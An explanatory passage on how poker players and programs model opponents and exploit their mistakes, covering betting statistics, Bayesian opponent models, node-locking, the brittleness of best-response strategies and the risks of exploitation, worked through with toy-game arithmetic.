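Steve Zolotow, a professional gambler, disagrees in Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory And Poker Solvers*. He accepts that equilibrium play gains from "pure mistakes", plays that are never right, but says that players make few of them, most commonly by playing a few hands they should fold. In his view, a big winner has to exploit opponents who make plays too often or too rarely. His example is an opponent whose half-pot bets on the final round are bluffs half the time, instead of a quarter. Calling with a medium-strength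 hand then wins half the pot on average. A player following the equilibrium strategy calls two thirds of the time, so one who always calls wins an extra sixth of the pot per bet.

Zolotow is right about that bet, but his conclusion that solver strategies avoid losses without producing wins goes too far. In any session, an opponent can play a few hands too many before the flop, and an equilibrium player profits each time. The disagreement is about how much of a typical player's losses come from gifts and how much from wrong frequencies.

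Among the computer opponents described earlier, equilibrium play took most of the available winnings from the agent that always folded, but very little from the Leduc maniac. Human opponents fall somewhere between, and even the best lose something to a balanced strategy. Ganzfried notes in *Mistakes in Games* that programs built on approximate equilibria have beaten some of the strongest players.

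## How do players and programs find an opponent's mistakes and use them?

To exploit an opponent, a player observes how they act, estimates their strategy and chooses a response to that estimate. The examples so far skipped the first two steps by assuming the opponent's strategy, such as always calling with the queen in Kuhn poker. In a real match, the player has to discover the strategy, usually without seeing the opponent's cards.

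### Betting statistics

Most human players begin by counting their opponents' actions. Tracking software for online poker records how often each opponent voluntarily puts money into the pot, raises before the flop, folds to a bet and so on. These actions are public, so the counts don't depend on seeing any cards.

*AlphaExploitem* lists the usual player types, which are based on two of these rates. "Loose" players enter many hands and "tight" players few, while "aggressive" players mostly raise and "passive" players mostly call. A loose-passive player is a "calling station" and a tight-passive player is a "nit". These labels are too coarse to act on, because the same person may fold too much in one situation and call too much in another. Poker Academy advises players to state an opponent's weakness as a frequency, such as folding to 30 percent of flop bets where the solver folds to 60 percent.

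Players can also reveal information about their hands through their bet sizes. In *Exploiting GTO Bet Sizing*, Galfond describes an opponent who bluffs exactly as often as a solver but divides hands between bet sizes too neatly. This opponent bets three quarters of the pot with hands such as two aces or ace-king, and a quarter of the pot with weaker kings, queens and small pairs. A player with ace-queen should fold to the large bet. The solver sometimes makes that bet with two tens, partly so that ace-queen isn't an easy fold, but this opponent doesn't. Galfond says the habit is common because people roughly remember which hands suit which size and forget to mix them.

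### Folded hands stay hidden

A player sees the opponent's cards only at showdown, and the hands that get there are not a fair sample of the hands the opponent plays. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets the king 60 times. The second player has the jack about 30 times and the queen about 30 times, calls with 10 of the queens, and folds the other 50 hands, including about 20 queens. The second player therefore calls with about one queen in three, which is the equilibrium rate, so there is nothing to exploit. But the first player sees only the 10 queens that called, which suggests an opponent who always calls with the queen.

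This correction is easy in Kuhn poker because the second player gets jacks and queens equally often and has made no earlier decision. In hold'em, an opponent who reaches the final round has already made several choices, and each one changed their range. To work out which hands the opponent folded, a player needs to know the opponent's strategy, which is what the player is trying to estimate.

In live games, the loser of a showdown can often discard their hand without showing it, while online sites typically reveal both hands (Ganzfried, 2025, *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*).

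A wrong estimate can also prevent a player from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) tested the program Vexbot, which relied on observed frequencies. After a few unlucky showdowns in one situation, Vexbot could estimate that its opponent would always show a winning hand there. It would then fold whenever that situation arose, reach no more showdowns, and keep the same estimate.

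*Game Arena* (2026), a project that tests language models by having them play each other, avoids the problem by revealing both players' private cards after every hand, even when a player folds. This rule change is meant to help the models learn about each other faster.

### How many hands a read takes

A player could skip the cards and simply check whether a new strategy wins more money, but luck makes this very slow. The average result over n hands has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single hand. For limit hold'em, the figure given earlier was about 5,000 mbb/hand. For an edge of 10 mbb/hand to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95 percent threshold, the player needs

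(1.96 × 5,000/10)² ≈ 960,000 hands.

If the players build larger pots and the standard deviation is 6,000 mbb/hand, the number of hands needed rises to about 1.4 million. Comparing two strategies from separate sets of results takes twice as many hands with each strategy.

Frequencies are much quicker to estimate. If an opponent folds about half the time, the standard error of the observed folding rate is about 0.5/√n after n observations. This table shows how many observations it takes, by the same threshold, to distinguish an opponent from one who folds exactly half the time.

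| Opponent's fold rate | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11 |
| 60% | 96 |
| 55% | 384 |
| 51% | 9,604 |

A large leak can therefore show up after a few dozen observations, long before it visibly affects anyone's winnings. But the table's figures include only the times the opponent faced that decision. If this happens once every 20 hands, 96 observations take nearly 2,000 hands. A player who checks 20 statistics should also expect about one to cross the threshold by luck. Poker Academy's advice to rely on tendencies seen in hundreds of situations is sensible for this reason.

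Southey and colleagues designed their methods for matches of two or three hundred hands, because people won't play many more against a program. In a match that short, most situations come up only a handful of times, so any estimate of the opponent's strategy depends heavily on what the player believed at the start.

### Starting from what other players do

Players can base their starting beliefs about a new opponent on how others at the same stakes play. In "mass data analysis", they collect large databases of hands and compare the average frequency of each action with a solver's. If players on average fold too often in some situation, a new opponent probably does too.

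To combine this belief with observations, a player can treat it as a number of imaginary hands. Suppose the pool folds 45 percent of the time and the player gives this as much weight as 20 observations. A new opponent then folds 8 times out of 10. The estimate is

(0.45 × 20 + 8)/(20 + 10) = 57 percent,

rather than the 80 percent in the raw count. If the opponent goes on to fold 160 times out of 200, the estimate rises to 77 percent and the starting belief hardly matters. The right number of imaginary hands depends on how much people in the pool differ. If they all play much alike, a few surprising folds are probably luck, and the pool average deserves more weight.

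### Bayesian models

Bayesian models extend this method to hidden cards. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) illustrates this with a game in which the opponent is equally likely to have a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. The starting belief about the jack is equivalent to having observed 4 big bets and 9 small ones, so the estimated chance of a big bet with the jack is 4/13, or 30.8 percent. For the king, it is equivalent to 10 big bets and 3 small ones.

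The opponent makes a big bet and the card stays hidden. Because big bets are more common with the king, the chance that it came from a jack is only 4/(4 + 10), or 29 percent. If the card was a jack, the estimate for the jack rises to 5/14, or 35.7 percent. If it was a king, the estimate for the jack stays at 30.8 percent. Weighting these two estimates by their probabilities gives 32.2 percent. The hidden bet moves the estimate less than a third as much as a jack shown at showdown would.

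With more hands, the calculation must cover every way of dividing the hidden bets among the possible cards. For example, there are 21 ways to divide 20 hidden big bets between kings and jacks. Ganzfried and Sun found that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of possible holdings and actions, so their method suits only small games.

Southey and colleagues made the problem manageable by comparing complete strategies. Before each match, their program drew 1,000 strategies at random from its prior, a probability distribution over how opponents might play. After each hand, it updated the probability of each strategy using Bayes' rule. If the hand reached showdown, it multiplied each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have taken those actions with the cards shown. If someone folded, it used the average chance over all the cards the opponent could have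 held.

The choice of prior mattered more in Texas hold'em than in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game. In Leduc, the researchers treated each decision separately and made every action equally likely on average. That prior would be useless in Texas hold'em, because a player almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. For Texas hold'em, an expert described opponents by a few general habits, such as how often they bluff compared with an equilibrium player, so a bluff in one hand changed the predictions for many other situations.

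Over 200 hands of Leduc hold'em, the Bayesian programs won clearly more than Vexbot did against opponents drawn from the prior. In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian program had a small advantage, and only late in the match. Southey and colleagues point out that an opponent drawn from the program's own prior is the easiest possible test.

### When more hands don't correct the model

In Leduc, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies usually dominated the others within 20 hands. Ganzfried shows that this can leave the model permanently wrong, even about an opponent who never changes strategy. He uses two rock-paper-scissors examples, each with three sampled strategies.

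In the first example, the opponent throws rock 80 percent of the time, but none of the sampled strategies throws it more than half the time. The program's estimate is a weighted average of the samples, so its estimate of how often the opponent throws rock can never exceed 50 percent.

In the second, the opponent throws each option a third of the time, which is exactly the average of the three samples:

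| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The program could represent the opponent perfectly by giving the samples equal weight, but Bayes' rule weights each sample by the probability that it alone produced all the throws. After 300 rounds with 100 throws of each kind, strategy A is more than 600 times as probable as C, because (0.032/0.030)^100 is about 635. With more rounds, the estimate approaches A, which throws rock too rarely.

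Neither error reduces winnings against these opponents. Paper is still the best reply in the first example, and every reply breaks even in the second. To measure how much such errors reduce winnings in poker, Ganzfried matched several methods against 100 randomly generated opponents in Kuhn poker. After 3,000 hands, the sampling methods won between 0.537 and 0.557 chips per hand on average, compared with 0.576 for a best response. The most profitable equilibrium strategy against each opponent averaged only 0.173. Playing from an imperfect model therefore won far more than playing without one, although random opponents are unusually weak.

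Ganzfried's own method searches all possible strategies for the most probable one, and won 0.573. He proves that its estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed, different strategies produce different observations, and every decision keeps coming up. Exploitative play can break the last condition, because a player who stops bluffing never learns how the opponent would respond if they bet those hands.

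Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, address the second rock-paper-scissors problem differently. Their program keeps a library of known styles and estimates how often the opponent uses each one, rather than looking for a single match. They also show that hidden cards need not limit a player's winnings in the long run, because if two opposing strategies would produce the same observations however the player acted, any given reply earns the same against both.

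The experiments show how much a good prior helps in a short match. Each program's score was how much less it won than a best response, as a fraction of the shortfall from assuming that the opponent acts at random. In Leduc hold'em, the program with a library of 48 styles got its score below 1 percent within 110 hands when the opponent played a mixture of those styles. Methods without a library hadn't reached that level after 46,800 hands.

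Against opponents who didn't fit the library, the program did no better than one that assumed random play, while a method without a library reduced the shortfall to about 6 percent after 46,800 hands. Both groups of opponents were extreme cases, since the researchers built the first from the library and gave the second random probabilities at every decision. Human opponents fit neither description, so a library of human styles would probably help less than it did against the first group and more than it did against the second.

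### The standard adjustments

A player can choose a response even from an uncertain estimate of an opponent's strategy. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a player's expected winnings against a range of possible strategies equal their expected winnings against the average of those strategies. If an opponent is equally likely to be someone who folds 80 percent of the time or someone who folds 40 percent, the bettor should play as if the opponent folds 60 percent of the time. This is right for a single hand, but over a match it can also help to try plays that reveal how often the opponent folds.

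The final-round game shows the two most common adjustments. The bettor again has 50 unbeatable hands and 50 worthless ones, and can make a pot-sized bet. A balanced bettor wins 75 pots whatever the caller does. The next table gives the best response.

| Caller folds | Worthless hands to bluff | Best response wins | Gain over balanced play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | All 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 60% of the time | All 50 | 80 | 5 |
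| 50% of the time | Any number | 75 | 0 |
| 40% of the time | None | 80 | 5 |
| Never | None | 100 | 25 |

The bettor should bluff more against someone who folds too much and less against someone who calls too much. As the fold rate passes 50 percent, the best response jumps from bluffing with no weak hands to bluffing with all of them, but the gain near that point is tiny, only half a pot per 100 hands at 51 percent. The mistakes that take thousands of observations to detect are also the least profitable to exploit.

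Against a calling station, a player who calls too often, the bettor should also bet more hands for value, hoping that a worse hand calls. A final-round bet that can't be raised gains money if more than half the hands that call it are worse. A medium-strength hand often doesn't meet this condition against a careful player, but it may against a calling station, who calls with many weaker hands. A player facing a bet should fold more often against someone who rarely bluffs and call more often against someone who bluffs too much.

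An opponent's mistake in one round can reverse the right adjustment in the next. In *Want to Win in Theory or in Real Life*, Galfond considers an opponent who folds too often after the fourth shared card. Bluffing works well against this player in that round but less well in the final one, because they have already folded their weak hands and will call more often with the stronger range that remains. Galfond's best bluffing rate there falls from 33 percent to between 0 and 5 percent.

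### Node-locking

Players can use node-locking to find a response to an opponent's mistakes. They fix the opponent's action probabilities at one or more decision points, or nodes, and a solver computes an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

For example, a player can lock the second player's strategy in Kuhn poker so that they call every bet with the queen. The first player should then always bet the king and never bluff with the jack, as before. The solver must also set how often the first player calls with the queen after checking. Because the first player now bets every king, a check shows that they hold a jack or a queen. If the first player always folded the queen, the second player could bluff with every jack and cut the first player's result to −1/6 of a chip per hand. Calling two thirds of the time makes these bluffs unprofitable and guarantees the first player +1/18 of a chip per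 hand, as long as the second player keeps calling with the queen.

Node-locking therefore protects the player against an opponent who plays well everywhere else. A Card Player column treats this as a weakness, because someone who makes the locked mistake usually makes many others. If the opponent in the example also called with the jack, the first player should bet the queen too, but the solver's strategy would never include that bet. The column also warns that the lock may be inaccurate, particularly if it is based on data from the player pool instead of the opponent's own play.

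Poker Academy gives an example from a hold'em flop of two eights and a six, after the opponent checks. In equilibrium, the player makes a small bet with 65 percent of their range and never bets their whole stack. Poker Academy then set the opponent in its solver to play like an extreme calling station, who folds to a larger bet 47 percent of the time instead of 66 percent. Against this opponent, the solver bet the whole stack, 15 times the pot, with 71 percent of the range and made the small bet with 11 percent.

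Poker Academy advises against copying this. A real calling station would probably fold their worst hands to such an enormous bet, and most of these all-in bets would then lose money. The general lesson for players is to bluff less and bet larger with strong hands. Poker Academy also suggests locking only the decisions that the player has evidence about, and choosing a milder lock when the evidence is weak. If the solver shows little gain from a lock, the player should stay with the equilibrium strategy.

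### Shifting an equilibrium towards the opponent

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) describes a program that automates a similar process for limit hold'em. The program starts with a model of the opponent as playing an approximate equilibrium strategy, then adjusts the model to match the opponent's observed frequencies. It needs no database of human play and no expert to describe likely opponents.

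For the first 1,000 hands, the program plays an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions after each sequence of bets. It then estimates the frequency of each action with the imaginary-hands formula, giving the equilibrium a weight of 5 hands. If the equilibrium strategy raises 50 percent of the time and the opponent has raised 3 times out of 10, the estimate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or 37 percent. With 30 raises out of 100, the estimate is 31 percent.

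The program doesn't use the cards shown at showdown, so it must also estimate which hands the opponent raises. If the opponent raises 30 percent of the time and the equilibrium strategy raises 50 percent, the program removes the weakest hands from the equilibrium raising range until 30 percent remain. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the opponent chooses sensible hands to raise. The program then computes a best response to the whole model and repeats the process every 50 hands.

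Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their opponent-modelling program in matches of 3,000 hands, each played twice with the cards swapped. Against Tommybot, a weak entrant in a 2009 computer poker competition, it won 1,054 mbb/hand, compared with 552 for their equilibrium program. It also won more than the equilibrium program against the other six opponents. The researchers chose weak opponents because they expected opponent modelling to help most against them.

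The model could still be badly wrong about situations for which it had little data. In hand 1,006 of a match against a program that always raised, Ganzfried and Sandholm's program reached the final round with a ten-high hand after many raises. Earlier hands had shown that the opponent raised repeatedly with weak hands. But the program's own equilibrium strategy had almost never raised repeatedly on the final round, so it had few observations of how the opponent would respond. It therefore assumed that weak hands would fold, as they would in equilibrium, and raised as a bluff. The opponent raised again, as always, and the program lost a large pot. Its win rate fell for several hundred hands until it had enough observations to recover.

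### Models that learn from past hands

More recent programs learn how to interpret an opponent's record instead of following a formula. *AlphaExploitem* trains a neural network that reads every action and every revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of the network summarises each hand, and another combines the summaries. The program then chooses its action based on the combined summary, its own cards and the betting so far. When the researchers hid the record of past hands from the trained program, it won about half as much in Leduc hold'em.

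The opponents a program trains against serve as its prior. *AlphaExploitem* trained at Leduc poker against earlier versions of itself and eight fixed styles, including a nit, a maniac and a calling station. It did about as well against twelve new styles, but these were combinations or altered versions of the training styles, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a completely different player.

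Caen and colleagues give their network the details of the current hand and statistics about the opponent. These statistics show how often the opponent folds, calls and raises overall, in each of Leduc's two rounds, and when facing a raise or not. In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the opponent's actions while an equilibrium strategy plays the hands. In the second stage, it learns to play more like a best response, especially against the most exploitable opponents.

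The program still did worse than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent who called somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much, when the standard adjustment is to bluff less. They conclude that besides predicting accurately, the program has to learn how to respond to its predictions.

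## Why does exploiting an opponent expose the exploiter?

Only equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. A player can choose the equilibrium strategy that wins the most from an opponent's mistakes, such as a = 1/3 in Kuhn poker against someone who calls with the jack. To win more than that, the player has to play a non-equilibrium strategy, and some opposing strategy can then keep their expected winnings below the value of the game. The size of the possible loss relative to the gain depends mainly on how large the opponent's mistake is.

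### What a deviation gains and risks

In the final-round game, the pot and the bet are both 1 unit and the bettor's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. Let F be the probability that the caller folds and f the fraction of worthless hands that the bettor bluffs. An unbeatable hand earns 2 − F on average and a bluff earns F − (1 − F) = 2F − 1, so the bettor averages

0.5(2 − F) + 0.5f(2F − 1).

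A balanced bettor, with f = 1/2, gets 0.75 per hand whatever F is. A bettor who bluffs with every worthless hand gets 0.5 + 0.5F, which is 0.80 against a caller who folds 60 percent of the time. If the caller notices and starts calling every bet, the bettor gets only 0.50. The bettor therefore makes 0.05 more per hand than with balanced play while the caller keeps folding too much, but 0.25 less once the caller adjusts.

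Let r be the probability that the caller still folds 60 percent of the time. Bluffing every worthless hand is better than balanced play when

0.05r > 0.25(1 − r), which gives r > 5/6.

If the caller folds 60 percent of the time before adjusting and never afterward, bluffing is profitable only when the bettor is more than 5/6 (about 83 percent) sure that the caller hasn't adjusted. At exactly 5/6, the caller's average folding rate is 5/6 × 60 = 50 percent, the rate at which bluffs break even.

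A more cautious bettor might deviate half as far, bluffing with three quarters of the worthless hands. This earns 0.775 if the caller hasn't adjusted and 0.625 if the caller always calls. The gain falls to 0.025 and the loss to 0.125, so the bettor still needs to be 5/6 sure that the caller hasn't adjusted. A smaller deviation reduces the expected loss from a bad gamble but doesn't make it a good one. It can make sense for other reasons, for example if the caller is less likely to notice it.

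The next table shows how the required confidence changes with the caller's mistake, for a bettor who bluffs with every worthless hand.

| Caller folds | Gain if the caller hasn't adjusted | Loss if the caller now always calls | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 0.005 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 0.05 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Always | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

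Zolotow (2024) warns in *Three Types Of Exploitation* that a counter-exploit usually gains more than the original exploit, and advises players to be very wary of extreme adjustments. In this game he is right unless the caller folds every time.

Kuhn poker has an exception, an exploit that gains twice as much as it risks. When the second player always calls a bet with the queen, the first player's best response gains 1/9 of a chip per hand over equilibrium play. Suppose the first player uses a version of this response that calls with the queen two thirds of the time after checking. If the second player then switches to always folding the queen, the first player's average drops from the equilibrium value of −1/18 to −1/9, a loss of 1/18. The exploit therefore breaks even if there is a one-third chance that the second player hasn't adjusted.

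The two games differ in how far the opponent starts from the balanced rate. The caller who folds 60 percent of the time is 10 percentage points above the balanced rate and can go as far as 50 points below it. The second player in Kuhn poker should call with the queen a third of the time, so always calling is 67 points too high and always folding is 33 points too low. In both games, the ratio of gain to loss equals the ratio of these distances.

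### Why best responses are extreme

The bettor's best response jumps from never bluffing to bluffing at every opportunity as the caller's folding rate passes 50 percent, because each extra bluff changes the bettor's average winnings by the same amount. At any other folding rate, bluffing only some of the time earns less than the best response, unless the caller reacts to the bettor's strategy.

sovrynn, in *Poker Toy Game II*, demonstrates this with a solver. One player holds two kings, and the other holds either two aces or a weak ace, such as ace-deuce. In equilibrium, the kings fold to a bet 39 percent of the time. When sovrynn locked this rate at 40 percent, the solver bluffed with every weak ace. At 35 percent it never bluffed. The response to the kings' own betting was even more sensitive. The kings bet 54 percent of the time after a check in equilibrium. At 55 percent the solver always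 checked the aces as a trap, and at 53 percent it never did.

Although the strategy changes abruptly, the winnings change smoothly. A bettor who believes that a caller folds 51 percent of the time, when the true figure is 49 percent, averages 0.745 instead of 0.75. Ganzfried and Sun prove more generally that a slightly wrong model reduces winnings only slightly. The danger comes from a badly wrong model, or from an opponent who changes strategy substantially after the player has committed to an extreme response.

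In a full game, a best response makes such a jump at every decision. The algorithm in Johanson's thesis computes the expected value of each action in each situation and selects the best one, so the resulting strategy never randomises. Expected value against the modelled opponent gives no reason to protect a range that this opponent doesn't attack, or to bluff at a sensible rate where this opponent never folds.

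### Best responses against the wrong opponent

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured how badly best responses in limit hold'em do against opponents other than the ones they were built to beat. They used seven target programs. PsOpti4 was an early near-equilibrium program, sold as "Sparbot", and PsOpti6 was a later, weaker variant. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were newer near-equilibrium programs. A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitative programs, and both had very large weaknesses.

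The researchers couldn't compute a best response in the full game, so they used an approximation called a "frequentist best response". First they recorded the target playing, typically for five million hands, with all the private cards visible. They then grouped similar hands to make a smaller game, and counted how often the target folded, called and raised in each situation. Their model of the target used the same frequencies, and always called in situations where they had no observations. Finally, they computed a best response to the model in the smaller game.

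During the recording, the target played against a simple program that called or raised at random and never folded. This kept hands going and led to unusual situations. Johanson found that recordings of PsOpti4 playing itself were of little use, even in large numbers. The rules allow four bets per round, but PsOpti4 planned for at most three and ignored the fourth when counting the pot. It never made a fourth bet against itself, so this fault didn't appear in those recordings.

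Each response then played against its own target, the other six targets and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program computed with counterfactual regret minimisation. Most pairings lasted ten matches of 500,000 hands, and each deal was replayed with the cards swapped, so luck had little effect. The table shows the average winnings of the program in each row, in mbb/hand.

| Program | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
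|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR5 | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 | −129 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 | −14 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1,048 | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 | −148 |
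| Response to S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −32 | −87 | 3 |
| Response to S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −46 | −109 | −11 |
| Response to S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | 33 | −41 | 2 |

Johanson and colleagues conclude that best responses are "brittle". The response built to beat A60 won 2,170 mbb/hand from it but lost to every other opponent. Against A80 it lost 701, nearly as much as the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. A60 was a very weak program, yet it beat all six responses built for other targets. CFR5 won only 93 from A60, but it lost to none of the seven targets and had by far the best average, 56 mbb/hand.

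A player who is sure of the opponent's identity should still use the best response, and sometimes needs to be much less than sure. The response to A60 won 2,077 more than CFR5 did against A60. Against the other seven opponents it lost an average of 472, while CFR5 won 51, a difference of 523. If those seven are equally likely, the response is the better choice whenever the chance of facing A60 is above

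523/(2,077 + 523) = 20 percent.

The same calculation gives 69 percent for PsOpti4 and 80 percent for S2298, whose response won only 16 more than CFR5. As in the final-round game, exploiting smaller mistakes requires more confidence. The programs in the table weren't designed to beat the responses, which lost only because they were playing the wrong opponent. A worst-case opponent would therefore raise all these figures.

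A response built to exploit one opponent could lose most of its benefit against a very similar one. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the computation ran. The response built for S1399 won 75 mbb/hand from S1239, while the response built for S1239 won 106. CFR5 won 70 without modelling any opponent. The response built for S1399 therefore kept only 5 of the 36 mbb/hand available from exploiting S1239.

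Trying several responses and keeping the one that works does not reliably avoid these losses. Johanson and colleagues tested a team of responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, using an algorithm that gradually favoured whichever had won the most. In 1,000-hand matches against those four targets, the team won more than CFR5 on average, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than CFR5 against each of the other three, and it also did poorly against two programs from outside the group. Every trial of an unsuitable response loses money, so the researchers developed a less exploitable kind, called restricted Nash responses.

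These tests also gave the exploiter far more information than a player gets in a match. Johanson reports that 10,000 recorded hands were enough to build a response that beat A80, but a response to S2298 needed 600,000 just to break even.

### False weakness

An opponent can also mislead the exploiter on purpose, by playing with a visible fault until the exploiter responds and then punishing the response. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem". *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to a 2007 paper by Sandholm and argues that most methods of exploitation still don't deal with both deception and inaccurate models.

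In the final-round game, this trick costs almost nothing. A caller who folds 60 percent of the time loses nothing to a balanced bettor, so the caller can keep folding that often until the bettor notices. Once the bettor responds by bluffing with every worthless hand, the caller loses 0.05 pots per hand. If the caller continues for 20 more hands and then calls every bet for the next 20, the caller loses 1 pot in the first stretch and wins 5 in the second.

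An expected-value mistake is more expensive to fake than a wrong frequency. In Kuhn poker, for example, someone who calls with the jack immediately loses money to any first player who sometimes bets the king. An opponent might still accept a small loss early in a long match.

The exploiter can also use deception. Sklansky, in *Poker Strategy With David Sklansky*, recalls the final of a five-card draw tournament at the 1982 World Series of Poker. The rules required the first player to raise or fold, and raising with any hand was immediately profitable if the opponent folded more than half the time. Sklansky's opponent was folding about two thirds of the time, so in theory he should have raised every hand. He folded a few because he was fairly sure that constant raising would make the opponent realise the mistake.

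A smaller deviation can win more overall, even though it doesn't change the break-even confidence. A bettor who makes half the deviation in the final-round game gains 0.025 per hand instead of 0.05, but wins more in total if the caller takes more than twice as long to notice.

In *Want to Win in Theory or in Real Life*, Galfond describes making an exploitative adjustment about 85 percent of the time against opponents he respects. This limits the damage from a counter-adjustment and makes his own change harder to detect. It also helps him notice when his read is out of date. If his adjustment is to fold, he still calls the other 15 percent of the time, and those calls can reveal unexpected bluffs that he would never see if he always folded.

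### Cycles of adjustment

When both players keep adjusting, neither stays ahead for long. Scientific American describes players who adapt and counter-adapt until neither can improve, but this needn't happen if each adjustment is a full best response to the other player's latest strategy. In that case, the final-round game produces the endless cycle that solvers have to avoid. The table shows what the bettor earns at each stage:

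| Worthless hands bluffed | Caller | Bettor's average | Who changes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Always folds | 1 | Caller |
| All | Always calls | 0.5 | Bettor |
| None | Always calls | 1 | Caller |
| None | Always folds | 0.5 | Bettor |

If each stage lasts equally long, the bettor averages 0.75, exactly what balanced play earns without any effort. A player who reacts faster than the opponent spends less time in the bad stages and comes out ahead. (The players can approach equilibrium by responding to each other's whole record instead of the latest strategy, because the old hands dampen each change.)

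Reacting faster may not be enough when the original mistake is small. Suppose the bettor starts bluffing with every worthless hand against the caller who folds 60 percent of the time. A balanced bettor bets only three quarters of all hands, and so would bet 16 times in a row about 1 percent of the time. An attentive caller could become suspicious by then, after losing 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 pots. If the caller switches to calling every bet, the bettor might notice after five calls in a row, which had about a 1 percent chance at the old rate. Those five hands cost the bettor 1.25 pots, so the bettor loses overall despite reacting in less than a third as many hands as the caller.

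For this reason, professionals choose whom to exploit. Scientific American quotes Igor Kurganov, a former professional, as saying that exploiting an opponent works better the more certain you are that you understand the game better than they do. He makes fewer exploitative adjustments against players who seem at least as good as he is.

### Opponents who never adjust

Many opponents will never start such a cycle. In Card Player's discussion of the two styles, the poker author Matthew Janda says that the vast majority of players are hobbyists, and nearly all of them have significant weaknesses. The adjustments that work against them are often simple, such as betting strong hands aggressively and rarely bluffing against someone who hates to fold. Janda adds that everyone else at the table also wants the weak player's chips, so a cautious player may be too late to win them. Sklansky argues that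 the worse opponents play, the more money a player gives up by staying with an equilibrium strategy.

This objection is strong when the opponent's mistakes are large. A player who bets expecting a fold every time can be wrong nearly half the time and still profit, and an inattentive amateur probably won't adjust during the session.

Even an opponent who never adjusts can beat an exploiter who has the wrong model. None of the programs in the 2007 experiment adapted, yet the best responses lost to most of them. In *Robots Enjoy Poker, Too*, Little considers this the major problem with maximum exploitation. A player who folds to most bets because they believe an opponent never bluffs will lose heavily if that opponent bluffs a lot. Ganzfried and Sun list several ways a model can be wrong even without deception. The sample may be small and unrepresentative, the starting beliefs may be mistaken,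 or a run of unusual cards may have given the opponent a misleading image.

A small sample also makes the likely gain smaller than it looks. Suppose a caller has folded 12 times out of 20. If the bettor uses the imaginary-hands formula, again with a pool average of 45 percent and a weight of 20 observations, the estimated folding rate is only 52.5 percent. Bluffing with every worthless hand then gains an expected 0.0125 per hand, a quarter of the gain calculated from the raw rate of 60 percent. A 5 percent chance that the caller has started calling every bet would cancel this gain. With 120 folds out of 200, the estimate rises to 58.6 percent, and the chance needed to cancel the gain rises to nearly 15 percent.

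Little advises players to use a fundamentally sound strategy, adjusted slightly for the mistakes of the average player in the game, until they have fairly certain evidence about a specific opponent.

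## How can exploitation be held to a chosen amount of risk?

An exploitative player can sometimes cut the risk of a strategy without winning any less from the opponent. In Kuhn poker, one exploiter always bets the king and never bluffs with the jack. Against a second player who always calls a bet with the queen, this exploiter wins 1/9 of a chip per hand more than the value of the game. The exploiter also chooses c, the probability of calling with the queen after checking. The value of c doesn't affect the exploiter's average winnings against this opponent, who bluffs with a third of their jacks, because calling and folding with the queen then have the same expected value.

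Other opponents can take advantage of a poor choice of c. A worst-case opponent knows that every bet comes from a king, and folds the jack and the queen. After a check, this opponent always bets the king but has to decide whether to bluff with the jack. The exploiter must then have the queen, so checking the jack loses 1 chip. Bluffing wins 1 chip if the queen folds and loses 2 if it calls, which averages

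(1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c.

Bluffing is therefore better than checking whenever c is below 2/3. The table shows the exploiter's average result against the worst-case opponent on each of the six equally likely deals.

| Exploiter's card | Opponent's card | c = 1/3 | c = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 0 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 | −5/3 |
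| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | −2/9 | −1/9 |

The value of the game is −1/18, so the exploitability is 1/6 at c = 1/3 and 1/18 at c = 2/3. Calling more often removes two thirds of the risk without reducing winnings against the player who always calls with the queen. Calling every time would raise the exploitability to 1/9, because the queen would lose more to the king.

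### Limiting the worst case

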